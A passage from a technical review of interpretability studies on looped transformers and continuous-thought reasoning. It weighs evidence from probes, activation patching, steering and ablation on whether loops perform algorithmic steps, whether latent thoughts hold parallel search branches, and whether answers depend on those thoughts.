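For a list of 32 rearrangements, a model trained with 32 loops solves one position per loop, and a model trained with eight solves four. The speed is close to the slowest that would finish in time:

$$v \approx \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{T_{\text{train}}}$$

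This held across 23 models and an eightfold range of required speeds. It is much better evidence that training has an effect than the ring results are, because the block stays the same size. On this account, one loop matches one step when the model is trained with as many loops as there are steps.

The models could have worked faster by combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combining those pairs, and so on, which takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary transformers learn parallel methods like this, but their looped models learned the serial method.

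The formula has limits. On parity, the frontier moved at least 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, however many loops training allowed. On a harder task with 60 possible rearrangements, it moved only about 2.5 positions per loop when training required 4. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training is biased toward slow solutions as such, because they haven't shown that faster ones would be equally easy to learn.

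### Does the model use the steps it reveals?

Sesodia and colleagues used activation patching to test whether each loop carries out one step. They took a donor prompt with the same ring as the original prompt but a different start node, copied its states at the answer positions into the original run after a chosen loop, and let the remaining loops finish. In their example, the original walk starts at 3 and ends at 9, the donor's starts at 0 and ends at 7, and the patched model writes 7. In two of three six-hop runs, the model gave the donor's answer every time if the patch came after loop 2 or later. The third run reached 100% only when the patch came after loop 6.

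The copied state determines which walk the model finishes, but the test can't show that the model moves on from a current node. The result would be the same if the state contained only the donor's start node or final answer.

A second, more direct test uses a donor with a different ring but the same start node. If the state holds only the walk's current node, the model should continue from the donor's node along the original ring's links. The model did this more often than chance in only one of five runs, and in that run it did so in at most 19% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. The donor's state may carry other information about its own ring that interferes with the original one. Still, the causal evidence for a step-by-step walk is weaker than the staircase pattern suggests.

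The rearrangement task provides stronger causal evidence. Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position after one loop and let the model continue. This never affected earlier positions. Later positions gave wrong answers if the frontier had not yet reached them, but were unaffected if it had already passed them. The boundary between these two groups moved at the same speed as the decoded frontier, as expected if each new answer depends on the stored result before it.

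In most of the models, damage to the result at the replaced position was almost always permanent once the frontier had passed. But one model trained on the 60 rearrangements repaired nearly all of the damage within a loop, so an intervention on that model could seem to have no effect even if the replaced state had been important earlier.

### Runs that break the pattern

Some successful runs do not show the staircase, including the 16-loop model whose middle hops never became decodable. When stopped at loop 13 on four-hop questions, that model gave hop 2, hop 3 and the answer a probability of 28% each, whereas another run of the same design produced the three nodes in turn. For each number of loops, the logit lens showed the steps in order in only one run. In the other runs, it showed only the final answer, even when probes could decode the steps.

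Longer walks were also difficult. On a 32-node ring, where walks of up to 15 hops have no shorter route, the eight-loop model learned the first six hops in one run, only the first in another and none in the third. The ordinary model never got past the first hop.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found even more variety in a similar task with ten nodes. They trained twelve models that differed only in their random seed. Each model ran a two-layer block eight times, and the loss covered only the last loop. They stopped each model after every loop and recorded its most common answer on eight-hop questions. In five models, the answer moved one node per loop. In two others, it moved two nodes per loop for four loops and then stopped moving. In another, it moved one node in some loops and two in others. In several, it followed an irregular path that included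 apparent backward jumps.

With eight hops and eight loops, the formula from the rearrangement task would predict one hop per loop in all twelve. The difference may come from the training signal. Zhang and colleagues require a correct answer at every position, so their loss covers all the partial results, and they usually tie the number of loops to the length of the input. Wu and colleagues always use eight loops for walks of one to eight hops and check only the end point, which constrains the route and the pace much less.

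### Steering the next loop

If the same weights can move one node in one loop and two in another, the difference has to come from the hidden state that enters the block. Wu and colleagues tested whether they could control it. They froze the block $F$ and trained a small linear map $J$ to adjust the state before the next loop:

$$h_{t+1} = F(J(h_t))$$

Suppose the ring runs from node 0 up to node 9, then back to 0, and the question asks for eight hops from node 0. A model trained with six loops finishes at node 8. The researchers then ran one more loop. With a map trained for one hop, the target is node 9, and with a map trained for two hops, it is node 0. On new graphs, the one-hop map reached its target in 99.6% of cases and the two-hop map in 98.2%. Without a map, the extra loop moved one hop 48.2% of the time.

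The map acts on each token separately, so the frozen block has to look up any link stored at another position. The maps also seem to rely on what the block has already learned. In three other models whose answers naturally moved two nodes per loop, using the two-hop map twice worked in 85% to 98% of cases, while using the one-hop map twice worked in 18% to 23%.

These maps can't run an algorithm for long, though. The one-hop map was right 56.3% of the time on its third consecutive use. By the eighth extra loop, mixed sequences of the two maps were right only 10.1% of the time, which is about chance for ten nodes. The experiment shows that changing the state can redirect the block, but not that the unmodified model controls its pace in a similar way.

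Wu and colleagues traced the effect to attention. An attention head's output is $z = \alpha V$, where the attention pattern $\alpha$ determines how much the head reads from each position and the values $V$ are what it reads there. When they copied only the patterns from a two-hop run into a one-hop run, the share of two-hop answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. Copying in the opposite direction raised the share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. These figures are averages over three models selected for moving at both speeds, so the effect may be weaker in others.

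The researchers repeated part of this work in Ouro-2.6B. Each prompt describes ten people passing a letter in a ring and asks who has it after a given number of passes. They fine-tuned Ouro on one to four passes, then trained a map on one to eight passes and applied it before loops 2, 3 and 4. On eight-pass questions, the model got 0 of 256 right without the map and 251 with it. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads from the run with the map into the run without it gave 248 correct answers. Copying the values instead, or using patterns from another loop, gave no correct answers.

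This is strong evidence that those 16 heads carry the effect of the map. But all of them are in the last seven of Ouro's 48 layers, during the final loop. By then, the steered run may already have located the right person, and the heads may just copy that name to the output. The patch is therefore weaker evidence about how Ouro makes each pass.

### Facts stored in the weights

In the ring tasks, the prompt contains every link, whereas *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied facts that the model has to memorise. To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model first has to recall John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. An ordinary transformer may recall Lennon in a late layer, when it has already passed the earlier layer that stores the fact about his spouse. A looped model can pass through the same layers again and retrieve that fact.

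The researchers used invented entities and kept 5% of the facts out of all two-hop training questions. A four-layer model run once couldn't combine these facts, but the same four layers looped twice learned to. In an ordinary eight-layer model, the logit lens showed the intermediate entity only from about layer 7 and never showed the final answer. In the two-loop model, patching the first loop's states at any layer affected the answer. This is consistent with the model recalling the first fact in the first loop and the second fact in the second loop.

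Longer chains don't fit a rule of one hop per loop. A model trained with seven loops and another trained with eight both learned to answer questions of up to 16 hops, an average of at least two hops per loop. With more loops at test time, the eight-loop model could answer questions of up to 24 hops. But too many loops made the models less accurate. The right answer's lead over the closest alternative rose to a peak and then shrank, even on questions the model had already solved.

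An earlier version of the experiment appeared to give much better results. Models trained on up to 40 hops performed well on 80, but activation patching showed that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations in the question. If many entities share an employer and many employers are in the same country, a model can predict the end of a long chain without using its beginning. Kohli and colleagues removed this shortcut by rebuilding the data so that the same relation never led from two different entities to the same one. High accuracy on long chains is therefore poor evidence of a long computation unless the task rules out such shortcuts.

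### Four states for counting ones

A parity model has a much simpler task, since it can read one bit at a time and remember only whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, found signs of such an algorithm by tracing which training examples influenced each loop.

Their method compares gradients, which describe how a small change in the weights would change the loss on an example. If a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$ have similar gradients, training on $z$ should help with $z'$. Because a looped model uses the same weights every time, the gradient on the test example is a sum with one part, $\phi_t$, for each loop. The influence of the training example therefore splits in the same way:

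$$\text{influence}(z, z') = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g(z) \cdot \phi_t(z')$$

Here $g(z)$ is the full gradient on the training example. The complete method adds up these scores over several saved versions of the model, weighted by learning rate.

The researchers ran their parity model for as many loops as the input had bits. On the alternating input 0101…, the influence rose and fell every four loops, and the hidden state at the answer position cycled through four clusters. A model that reads one bit per loop should show this four-loop cycle, because the running parity of 0101… repeats the pattern 0, 1, 1, 0.

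Kaissis and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with a small table that assigns a parity to each cluster. The table was always right on new alternating inputs. That alone is weak evidence, because the parity of an alternating input depends only on its length, so a loop counter could also get it right. But the same table was about 93% accurate on random 40-bit inputs, which all have the same length, so a counter wouldn't help. The clusters must therefore contain information about the parity itself. The researchers didn't alter the states, so the one-bit-per-loop account is plausible but not established.

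### From toy tasks to pretrained models

Sesodia and colleagues suggest two reasons why Lu and colleagues found little sign of intermediate steps in Huginn. The first is that Lu and colleagues used only lenses, which in the ring models often missed steps that probes could decode. The second is that the models were trained differently. Huginn was trained with a varying number of loops and truncated backpropagation, while each ring model had a fixed number of loops. The ring task also has a correct node at every step and includes walks of every length. Both explanations are reasonable, but Sesodia and colleagues didn't test either on Huginn.

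Some common tests can't show whether each loop carries out one step of an algorithm. Zhang and colleagues point out that once a state has reached a fixed point, skipping a loop changes nothing and successive loops look alike, whatever the earlier loops did. In 50 small models with enough correct answers to test, skipping a single loop never made a correct answer wrong, even though the models varied enormously in how well they handled longer inputs. Researchers looking for an algorithm have to examine the loops before the state settles.

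Language models trained on ordinary text seem to benefit from looping on simple reasoning tasks. Saunshi and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens and tested them on variable assignments, such as finding $d$ when $a = 1$, $b = 2$, $c = a$ and $d = b$. A four-layer block looped six times scored 56.9% on average, compared with 47.5% for an ordinary 24-layer model. The looped model did worse on factual questions answered from memory, scoring 6.7% against 11.2%. These results suggest that looping favours reasoning over memorisation, but they don't show what any loop computes.

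In another experiment, Wu and colleagues made a more direct comparison using two versions of Ouro-2.6B. The input is a list of 24 words, and each step of the task removes the leftmost pair of neighbouring opposites, such as "hot cold". One version was trained with a loss on the matching deletion after every loop, and its decoded answers advanced by one deletion per loop. The other was trained with a loss only on the final answer to questions about the first four deletions. It got 255 of 256 questions right by loop 3, including those about the fourth deletion. Ouro can therefore learn to make one deletion per loop, but it didn't keep to that schedule when the loss applied only to the final answer.

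Kaissis and colleagues also studied a 328-million-parameter chat model that they had converted to use loops. On GSM8k, the influence of training examples was concentrated in the last few loops, and the final loop usually contributed at least half of it. This was true whether the model ran for two loops or 16. The researchers suggest that the model may contain a hidden loop counter.

A model whose state settles would produce the same pattern without counting its loops. Suppose that each loop halves any change made to the previous state. A change in the final loop then has its full effect on the output, a change one loop earlier has half the effect, and a change two loops earlier has a quarter. Over many loops, the last one accounts for about half the total effect, regardless of the exact number of loops. Other converted models have shown shrinkage factors close to one half. The chat model's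 accuracy on GSM8k also stopped improving after four loops, so its influence scores are weak evidence that later loops carry out further steps.

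## Do continuous thoughts hold several search branches at once?

A continuous thought can hold several search branches at once, and small models trained from scratch on graph problems seem to use continuous thoughts this way. Pretrained models mostly don't use them this way. Under Soft Thinking, they follow the most likely word in each blend of words, and after Coconut training on ProsQA, they answer almost as well without continuous thoughts.

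Discussions of superposition often confuse three claims that need different evidence. A mathematical construction can show that a transformer is able to store several branches in one vector. Measurements on a trained model can show whether that model actually does so. Only an intervention can establish whether the branches help the model answer.

### A search tree read from forced words

The idea comes from Hao and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 with Coconut on ProsQA, the task of finding a path through a branching graph of invented categories. They didn't decode the thoughts directly. They cut the latent reasoning short and measured what the model would write next:

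1. The model reads the question and produces $k$ thoughts.
2. The researchers insert the marker that ends latent reasoning, so the model has to write the rest of the solution in words, starting from step $k+1$.
3. For each category that the model could name first, they multiply the probabilities of the tokens that spell it.

For a category $c$ spelled with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_m$, this gives

$$\text{value}(c) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(w_j \mid \text{question},\ k \text{ thoughts},\ \text{text so far},\ w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})$$

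If "lempus" took two tokens with probabilities 0.35 and 0.95, for example, its value would be 0.33.

In the paper's main example, Alex is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. After one thought, "lempus" had the highest value, 0.33. After two thoughts, "rorpus", which is on the branch through grimpus, had the highest, 0.87. A greedy search would have continued from lempus. Hao and colleagues therefore compare the process to breadth-first search, which visits every node one step away, then every node two steps away, and so on. Across the test set, the model spread its probability over several candidates after the first thought and concentrated it more after the second. Its values also separated right nodes from wrong ones more clearly near the ends of branches, where less of the graph is left to explore.

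These numbers are consistent with a parallel search, but also with ordinary uncertainty. Training rewards any language model for spreading its probability over several words when the text doesn't determine the next one. A model that had explored no branches could still give "lempus" 33%. The values also depend on more than the continuous thought, because the model can attend to the question again when it starts to write.

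Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, compared with 77.5% for a model trained on written reasoning steps. But a version trained with the same curriculum, which gradually removes the written steps from the training data, scored 95.5% without any continuous thoughts. The curriculum therefore seems to account for most of the gain.

### A thought as a sum of nodes

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a two-layer transformer is able to carry out such a search. Their prompt lists the links of a directed graph, then gives a start node and two possible destinations, only one of which is reachable. In their construction, the thought after $c$ steps is

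$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

Here $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the start, and $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$. The embeddings are orthonormal, so the inner product of $t_c$ and $u_v$ is positive if $v$ is in $V_c$ and zero otherwise.

Producing the next thought extends the set by one step:

- The first layer copies each link's source and target into separate parts of the vector at a marker token that follows the link.
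- In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose source it already contains and adds the targets of those links to itself.
- The feed-forward part deletes faint traces of other nodes and gives the remaining ones equal weight. Normalisation then rescales the vector to length one.

The same group's follow-up, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, reduces the attention step to a simple rule. If node $v$ has weight $\lambda_v$ in the current thought, its weight after attention is

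$$\beta_v = \lambda_v + \mu \sum_{u \to v} \lambda_u$$

The sum covers all nodes $u$ with a link to $v$, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the thought attends to links that start at its own nodes.

Suppose that A links to B and C, C links to B and D, and E links to D. The question is whether A leads to D or to E. With $\mu = 1$, the weights develop as follows:

| Node | Start | Thought 1 | Thought 2 after attention | Thought 2, final |
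|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The link from E to D receives no attention, because E is not in the thought. B is a dead end, but it receives weight from itself, A and C, so at first it outweighs D, the correct answer, three to one. The feed-forward part then evens out the weights. An answer token compares the two destinations, D and E. D has a weight of 0.5 and E has none, so the model answers D.

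A written chain has to start with either B or C. If it starts with C, it also finishes in two steps, but if it starts with B, it must backtrack. Zhu and colleagues prove that continuous thoughts need only as many steps as the graph's diameter, which is the greatest distance between two connected nodes. For ordinary transformers of fixed depth, the best known method with a written chain takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ nodes. Nobody has proved that a written chain needs that many, and Zhu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

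*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports a similar gap for looped models in experiments. On connectivity problems of size 32, a looped transformer reached 95.8% accuracy with four loops. A written chain of thought reached 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64.

### Superposition in a trained two-layer model

Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA questions that take three or four steps. It was almost always right, while a two-layer model with a written chain solved about 75% of the questions and a 12-layer one 83%. The researchers then measured how much attention each new thought paid to different kinds of links:

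| Links | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From unreachable nodes | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| From any reachable node | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| From nodes on the search frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The frontier consists of the nodes the search has just reached. At first the model attends to all of their links about equally, as in the construction. By step 4, it gives a link on the correct path almost four times as much attention as the average frontier link. The thoughts' similarity to the node embeddings follows the same order. The model seems to keep several branches, but it increasingly favours the correct one, and these measurements don't test whether it needs the others.

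The training data show only one path per question, so it is surprising that the model keeps other branches at all. In *Emergence of Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues explain this through the growth of $\mu$ during training:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} \propto d_* - F(\mu)$$

Here $d_*$ is the number of links into the correct next node from nodes already in the thought, and $F(\mu)$ is the average number of such links into the nodes the model currently predicts. As $\mu$ grows, the model shifts its predictions towards nodes with more of these links, which raises $F(\mu)$. Both stop growing once $F(\mu)$ equals $d_*$.

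In the five-node graph, the correct second node, D, has one such link, while the dead end B has two. If training used only relabelled copies of this graph, then by the formula $\mu$ would stop growing at about 0.39, where the model gives B 2.2 times the probability of D. If $\mu$ reached 10, B would be about 570 times as likely as D, leaving D with almost no probability. The model keeps several branches because the correct node isn't always the one with the most incoming links. If it always is, $\mu$ grows without limit. $\mu$ also grows without limit under a loss that rewards the model for naming any reachable node, even though that loss might seem better suited to teaching a broad search.

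The proof applies to a much simplified model, with one adjustable number, linear attention and a first layer that already copies links correctly. In a real two-layer model, the preference for frontier links rose and then levelled off after about 125 passes through the data, as predicted. It also carried over to third and fourth thoughts before the model had trained on more than two thoughts. But this measure compares frontier links with all others, so it can't show how evenly the model divides its attention among the branches.

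In *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025) also get parallel branches, by training for them directly. Their method uses blends of word embeddings, as Soft Thinking does, but they collect several valid reasoning traces for a problem and train the model's word probabilities at each step to match how often each token appears across those traces. They also construct a one-layer transformer that solves the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a target.

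A parallel method can solve subset-sum problems by keeping every possible total. To find out whether some of 2, 5 and 9 add up to 11, it keeps 0 and 2, then 0, 2, 5 and 7, then eight totals, one of which is 11. The number of totals can double with each new number, so the vector holding them needs enough dimensions to keep them apart. A model trained on several traces at once should produce mixed thoughts, because its loss rewards them. Superposition is more surprising and harder to establish in Coconut, whose loss does not reward it.

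### Soft Thinking in large pretrained models

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for superposition in three settings: a pretrained model with no further training, pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut, and small models trained with continuous thoughts from scratch. They found signs of it only in the models trained from scratch.

For the untrained setting, they used Soft Thinking, mainly in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 64 layers. Every 50 steps, they ran the model twice, once with the blended input and once with only the embedding of its most likely word. They used the logit lens to compare the hidden states at five layers. The difference between the two runs almost vanished within the first quarter of the network. In the middle layers, the KL divergence between the two sets of word probabilities fell to about 0.0001. The hidden states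 had an average cosine similarity of 0.996.

One reason is that most blends were already close to a single word. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats, about as much as a mixture of 95% one word and 5% another. Many also combined brackets, punctuation marks or formatting characters, which hardly count as alternative lines of reasoning. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 3, 10 or 15 words in equal proportions, and these blends collapsed too. With three equal words at each step, QwQ-32B still solved 94.0% of MATH500 problems, compared with 97.1% for ordinary written reasoning. It must have used the context to recover a sensible reading, since the three words had equal weight.

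Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) chose their test cases more carefully in an earlier study, *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*. They selected points where the two most likely words led QwQ-32B towards different continuations, then blended the two words 60% to 40%. For the first two or three layers, words from both continuations appeared in the logit lens. After that, words from the stronger continuation dominated and most of those from the weaker one faded. A pretrained model may therefore hold two branches briefly within a single pass, but it seldom carries both into the next step.

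Wu and colleagues tested plain Soft Thinking in three 32-billion-parameter models. Averaged over eight benchmarks, it was 2 to 6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary sampling in all three. It behaved much like greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word. Adding random noise to the blends of words raised accuracy above that of ordinary written reasoning. But noise can change which word dominates a blend, so the gain may come from trying a different single path rather than following several at once.

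Soft inputs may also improve training without teaching the model to reason in them. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of up to hundreds of tokens, with noisy blends of words as inputs. The models performed best when they went back to ordinary words after training.

### Fine-tuned Coconut without its thoughts

For the fine-tuned setting, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the Coconut training on ProsQA with GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models. They then removed all the thoughts and checked which of the two possible answers the model rated more likely:

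| Model | Written chain | Coconut | Coconut with thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The researchers applied the output layer to the hidden state at each reasoning step to see what the thoughts contained, then calculated each category's share of the probability. Suppose Rex is a dax, every dax is a wug and a zug, every wug is a blicket, and the question is whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A step-by-step search should first favour "wug", the correct next node, perhaps with some probability on "zug", the wrong neighbour. It should favour "blicket", the target, only at the end.

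The model with a written chain followed this pattern. In fine-tuned GPT-2 with Coconut, the target had the largest share from start to finish. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the model works out the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from thought to thought.

This result and the search tree of Hao and colleagues come from the same task and base model but from different measurements, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Hao and colleagues made the model write the next step of a solution, and a model that already favours "blicket" as the answer can still split its probability among the categories that might lead there. The later study examined the thoughts themselves. It describes the original evidence as a logit-lens result, which isn't quite right, since the original values came from making the model write. Its plots show only how probability is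 shared among the graph's categories, so a target with the largest share could still have a low probability overall.

A few questions may be exceptions. Of 500 test questions, the Coconut model answered 17 correctly only with its thoughts. The target had only about 25% to 35% of the probability on those questions, so the answer wasn't fixed in advance. The thoughts may matter when one pass isn't enough, but 17 questions are too few to show how.

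### Small models trained from scratch

In the third setting, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of ProsQA with only 40 tokens. Here the correct next node had the largest share at the intermediate steps, its wrong neighbours kept a substantial part, and the balance changed from thought to thought. Removing the thoughts now did great damage:

| | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
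|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Thoughts removed | 13.8% | 16.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |

This is the best evidence so far that a trained model both holds several candidates and needs its thoughts, but it is weaker than the table suggests. Guessing would score about 50%, so lost information alone can't explain a score of 13.8%. The model must often have named some other node or consistently chosen the wrong option. During training, thoughts always came before the answer, and the model learned to name the first node after one thought, the second after two, and so on. Without any thoughts, it may have had no signal for which node to name.

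That curriculum also explains part of the decoded pattern, because the loss directly trains the model to make the correct next node readable after each thought, just as Ouro's loss makes each of its loops readable. The probability left on the wrong neighbours is more interesting, but again it could reflect either a stored branch or just uncertainty.

The result depends on depth too. Over three training runs, the two-layer models lost 65 percentage points on average without their thoughts. The four-layer models lost 64, but one of them still scored 61.8%. In models with eight and 12 layers, the loss was much smaller, and on three-step questions the target appeared early, with no sign of the intermediate nodes. These findings, in the paper's appendix, seem to conflict with its conclusion that greater depth doesn't lead to shortcuts. A deeper model can follow several links in one pass, so it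 has less need to spread the search over its thoughts, whether or not it was pretrained.

### Pretraining and width

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trace the collapse in pretrained models to next-word prediction, which rewards a model for concentrating probability on one word. They blended random words in equal proportions, fed the result to Pythia-1B, and measured the entropy of the word probabilities at each layer. Entropy fell sharply in the last layers of the trained model but stayed near its maximum in a copy with random weights. The fall developed gradually across checkpoints saved during pretraining.

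The explanation is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it. A model with random weights produces high-entropy predictions for every input, including a single word, so its high entropy isn't a sign of superposition. A trained model can also give one next word a high probability while holding two branches, if both branches continue with that word. And the fall in entropy occurs in the last layers, whereas Soft Thinking's blends had already become almost indistinguishable from single words by the middle of the network.

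Next-word training can't be the whole explanation. A small model trained first on written chains and then on continuous thoughts still kept several candidates. But written chains about 40 symbols are very different from ordinary pretraining, so the amount or variety of text may matter.

Width, the number of dimensions in the hidden state, had a larger effect than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768 dimensions scored 96.0%, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions scored 72.4%. No model with 64 dimensions or fewer scored above 68.3%, however many layers it had. This fits the theory, in which each token has its own direction and the hidden state has room for three copies. For 40 tokens, that takes 120 dimensions, plus some for position, although a trained model could pack them more tightly. But the narrowest models were about as accurate without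 their thoughts as with them. They seem to have failed to learn the task by any method, so their scores are weak evidence about superposition.

### Training a model to blend its steps

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, argue that Coconut gives the model the wrong kind of vector, because the last hidden state lies far from the word embeddings that the first layer normally receives. Their method, Latent-SFT, restricts each thought to a blend of those embeddings, weighted by word probabilities as in Soft Thinking.

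An encoder first compresses each segment of a written solution into one such blend. The blend must keep enough information for the model to write the rest of the solution. The model then learns to produce the blends itself. Random changes to the target proportions during training keep the model from memorising them.

With Llama-3.2-1B, Latent-SFT scored 52.4% on GSM8k using about 13 thoughts, while a model trained on written chains scored 49.4% using about 70 tokens. When the researchers replaced the blends with raw hidden states, accuracy fell to 41.1%, which is good evidence that the form of the vector matters. A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly better on harder competition problems than its written-chain counterpart, whose chains were limited to 4,000 tokens.

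Deng and colleagues then tested whether each thought compresses one solution or combines several. They wrote out alternative solutions to the same problems and estimated that the thoughts supported three to four of them on average. They also found that the thoughts packed together several tokens from the original solution, so compression and superposition may both be present.

The count of three or four solutions probably overstates the number of separate branches, because different solutions to one arithmetic problem share many numbers and operations. In the paper's example, two of the four paths begin with the same subtraction, 0.50 − 0.45. A blend that gives weight to a shared number could count as support for every path that contains it. The higher accuracy could also have other causes, since the same training shortens the reasoning and gives the model more familiar inputs.

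### Testing whether the branches help

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed every thought, which can show that a model depends on its thoughts but not that it depends on the alternative branches inside them. A more specific test would delete one branch at a time. If the model is searching in parallel, deleting a node on the correct path should cause errors, while deleting a dead end should cause few.

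Even this test can miss a node's importance if the model has enough thoughts to recover the node. In the five-node graph, suppose a researcher deletes C from the first thought, leaving A and B. In the second thought, A's link brings C back, but D is still missing, so the model can't choose between D and E. With a third thought, it would reach D, and the deletion would appear harmless even though C was on the only path to the answer. A fair test would have to limit the model to the minimum number of thoughts or delete the node again at every step.

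## Do the answers depend on the continuous thoughts?

Answers to arithmetic problems depend on the continuous thoughts, but answers to the logic puzzles in ProsQA and PrOntoQA hardly do. On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, the thoughts seem to matter a little. In one chess model, random vectors worked just as well as the thoughts. The size of the effect also depends on the model and on how researchers remove or alter the thoughts.

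### How many thoughts a model needs

Dilgren and Wiegreffe let their Coconut and CODI models produce between zero and five thoughts, then inserted the marker that ends latent reasoning, which forces an answer. They compared each early answer with the answer after all six thoughts. Suppose that a model answers one arithmetic problem like this:

| Thoughts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
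| Answer | 30 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The first match is 2, the smallest number of thoughts that gives the final answer. The stable match is 4, because the answer stays the same from there on. Neither measure depends on whether the answer is correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer with any number of thoughts has a stable match of 0.

The table shows the average stable match as a share of the full reasoning. For the written chains, the researchers removed whole steps instead of thoughts.

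| Task and base model | Written chain | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, GPT-2 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-1B | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| ProsQA, GPT-2 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ProsQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| PrOntoQA, GPT-2 | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| PrOntoQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

In arithmetic, Coconut needs about four of its six thoughts with GPT-2 and between one and two with Llama.

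### Logic puzzles

On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, the models had nearly always reached their final answer before the first continuous thought. The small number of options doesn't explain this, because two random guesses between two options would agree only half the time.

The probability of the final answer stayed near 1 on average, however many thoughts the model had, so the thoughts did little to make it more confident. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also replaced each thought with the average thought at its position, which removes any information specific to the question. Accuracy on the logic tasks changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found much the same when they removed the thoughts from fine-tuned Coconut models.

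Why, then, do Coconut and CODI beat ordinary models on ProsQA? The ordinary model that answers directly never sees the intermediate steps in training, whereas Coconut and CODI do. To make the comparison fair, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that can answer in three modes: directly, after a written chain, or after six thoughts. Special tokens select the mode, and all three modes share the same weights and training data. The ProsQA results were:

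| Model | Separate model, direct answers only | Three modes: direct | Three modes: thoughts | Three modes: written chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 76.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 87.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 76.0% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 87.8% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 94.8% |

With the same training, direct answers were as accurate as answers after continuous thoughts. Most of the apparent gain from latent reasoning on ProsQA therefore comes from the training data, from which the model seems to learn to solve the puzzle while it reads the question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that the models may still do some kind of search when they use continuous thoughts, even though they don't need it to reach the same accuracy.

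### Arithmetic

Average thoughts did much more damage in arithmetic. The last column shows separate models that the researchers trained only to answer directly.

| Model | Own thoughts | Average thoughts | Direct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 33.1% | 7.1% | 16.8% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.2% | 10.7% | 16.8% |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 35.7% | 29.9% | 30.1% |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 56.0% | 31.0% | 30.1% |

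Without useful thoughts, the two Llama models do about as well as the direct-answer model, which never had any. So the content of the thoughts adds about 25 points to the Llama CODI model's score but only 6 to the Llama Coconut model's. The GPT-2 models do much worse than the direct-answer model when they lack useful thoughts, perhaps because they never learned to answer without them.

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, reached a similar figure for CODI with Llama in two other ways. With no thoughts, the model kept about 30% accuracy on GSM8k. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 100 to each coordinate of the latent input, making the noise vector about a hundred times as long as a typical thought, accuracy fell from 55.6% to 27.5%. Three quite different interventions leave this model at roughly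 30%, so the result is unlikely to be a side effect of any one of them.

When Cui and colleagues added the same noise to the last token of a written chain, accuracy fell almost to zero. They take the contrast with latent models as a sign that latent models use shortcuts. But the written-chain models scored 0.4% and 0% on ProsQA, where guessing would give about 50%. The noise probably stopped them from producing a valid answer, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much they rely on their written steps.

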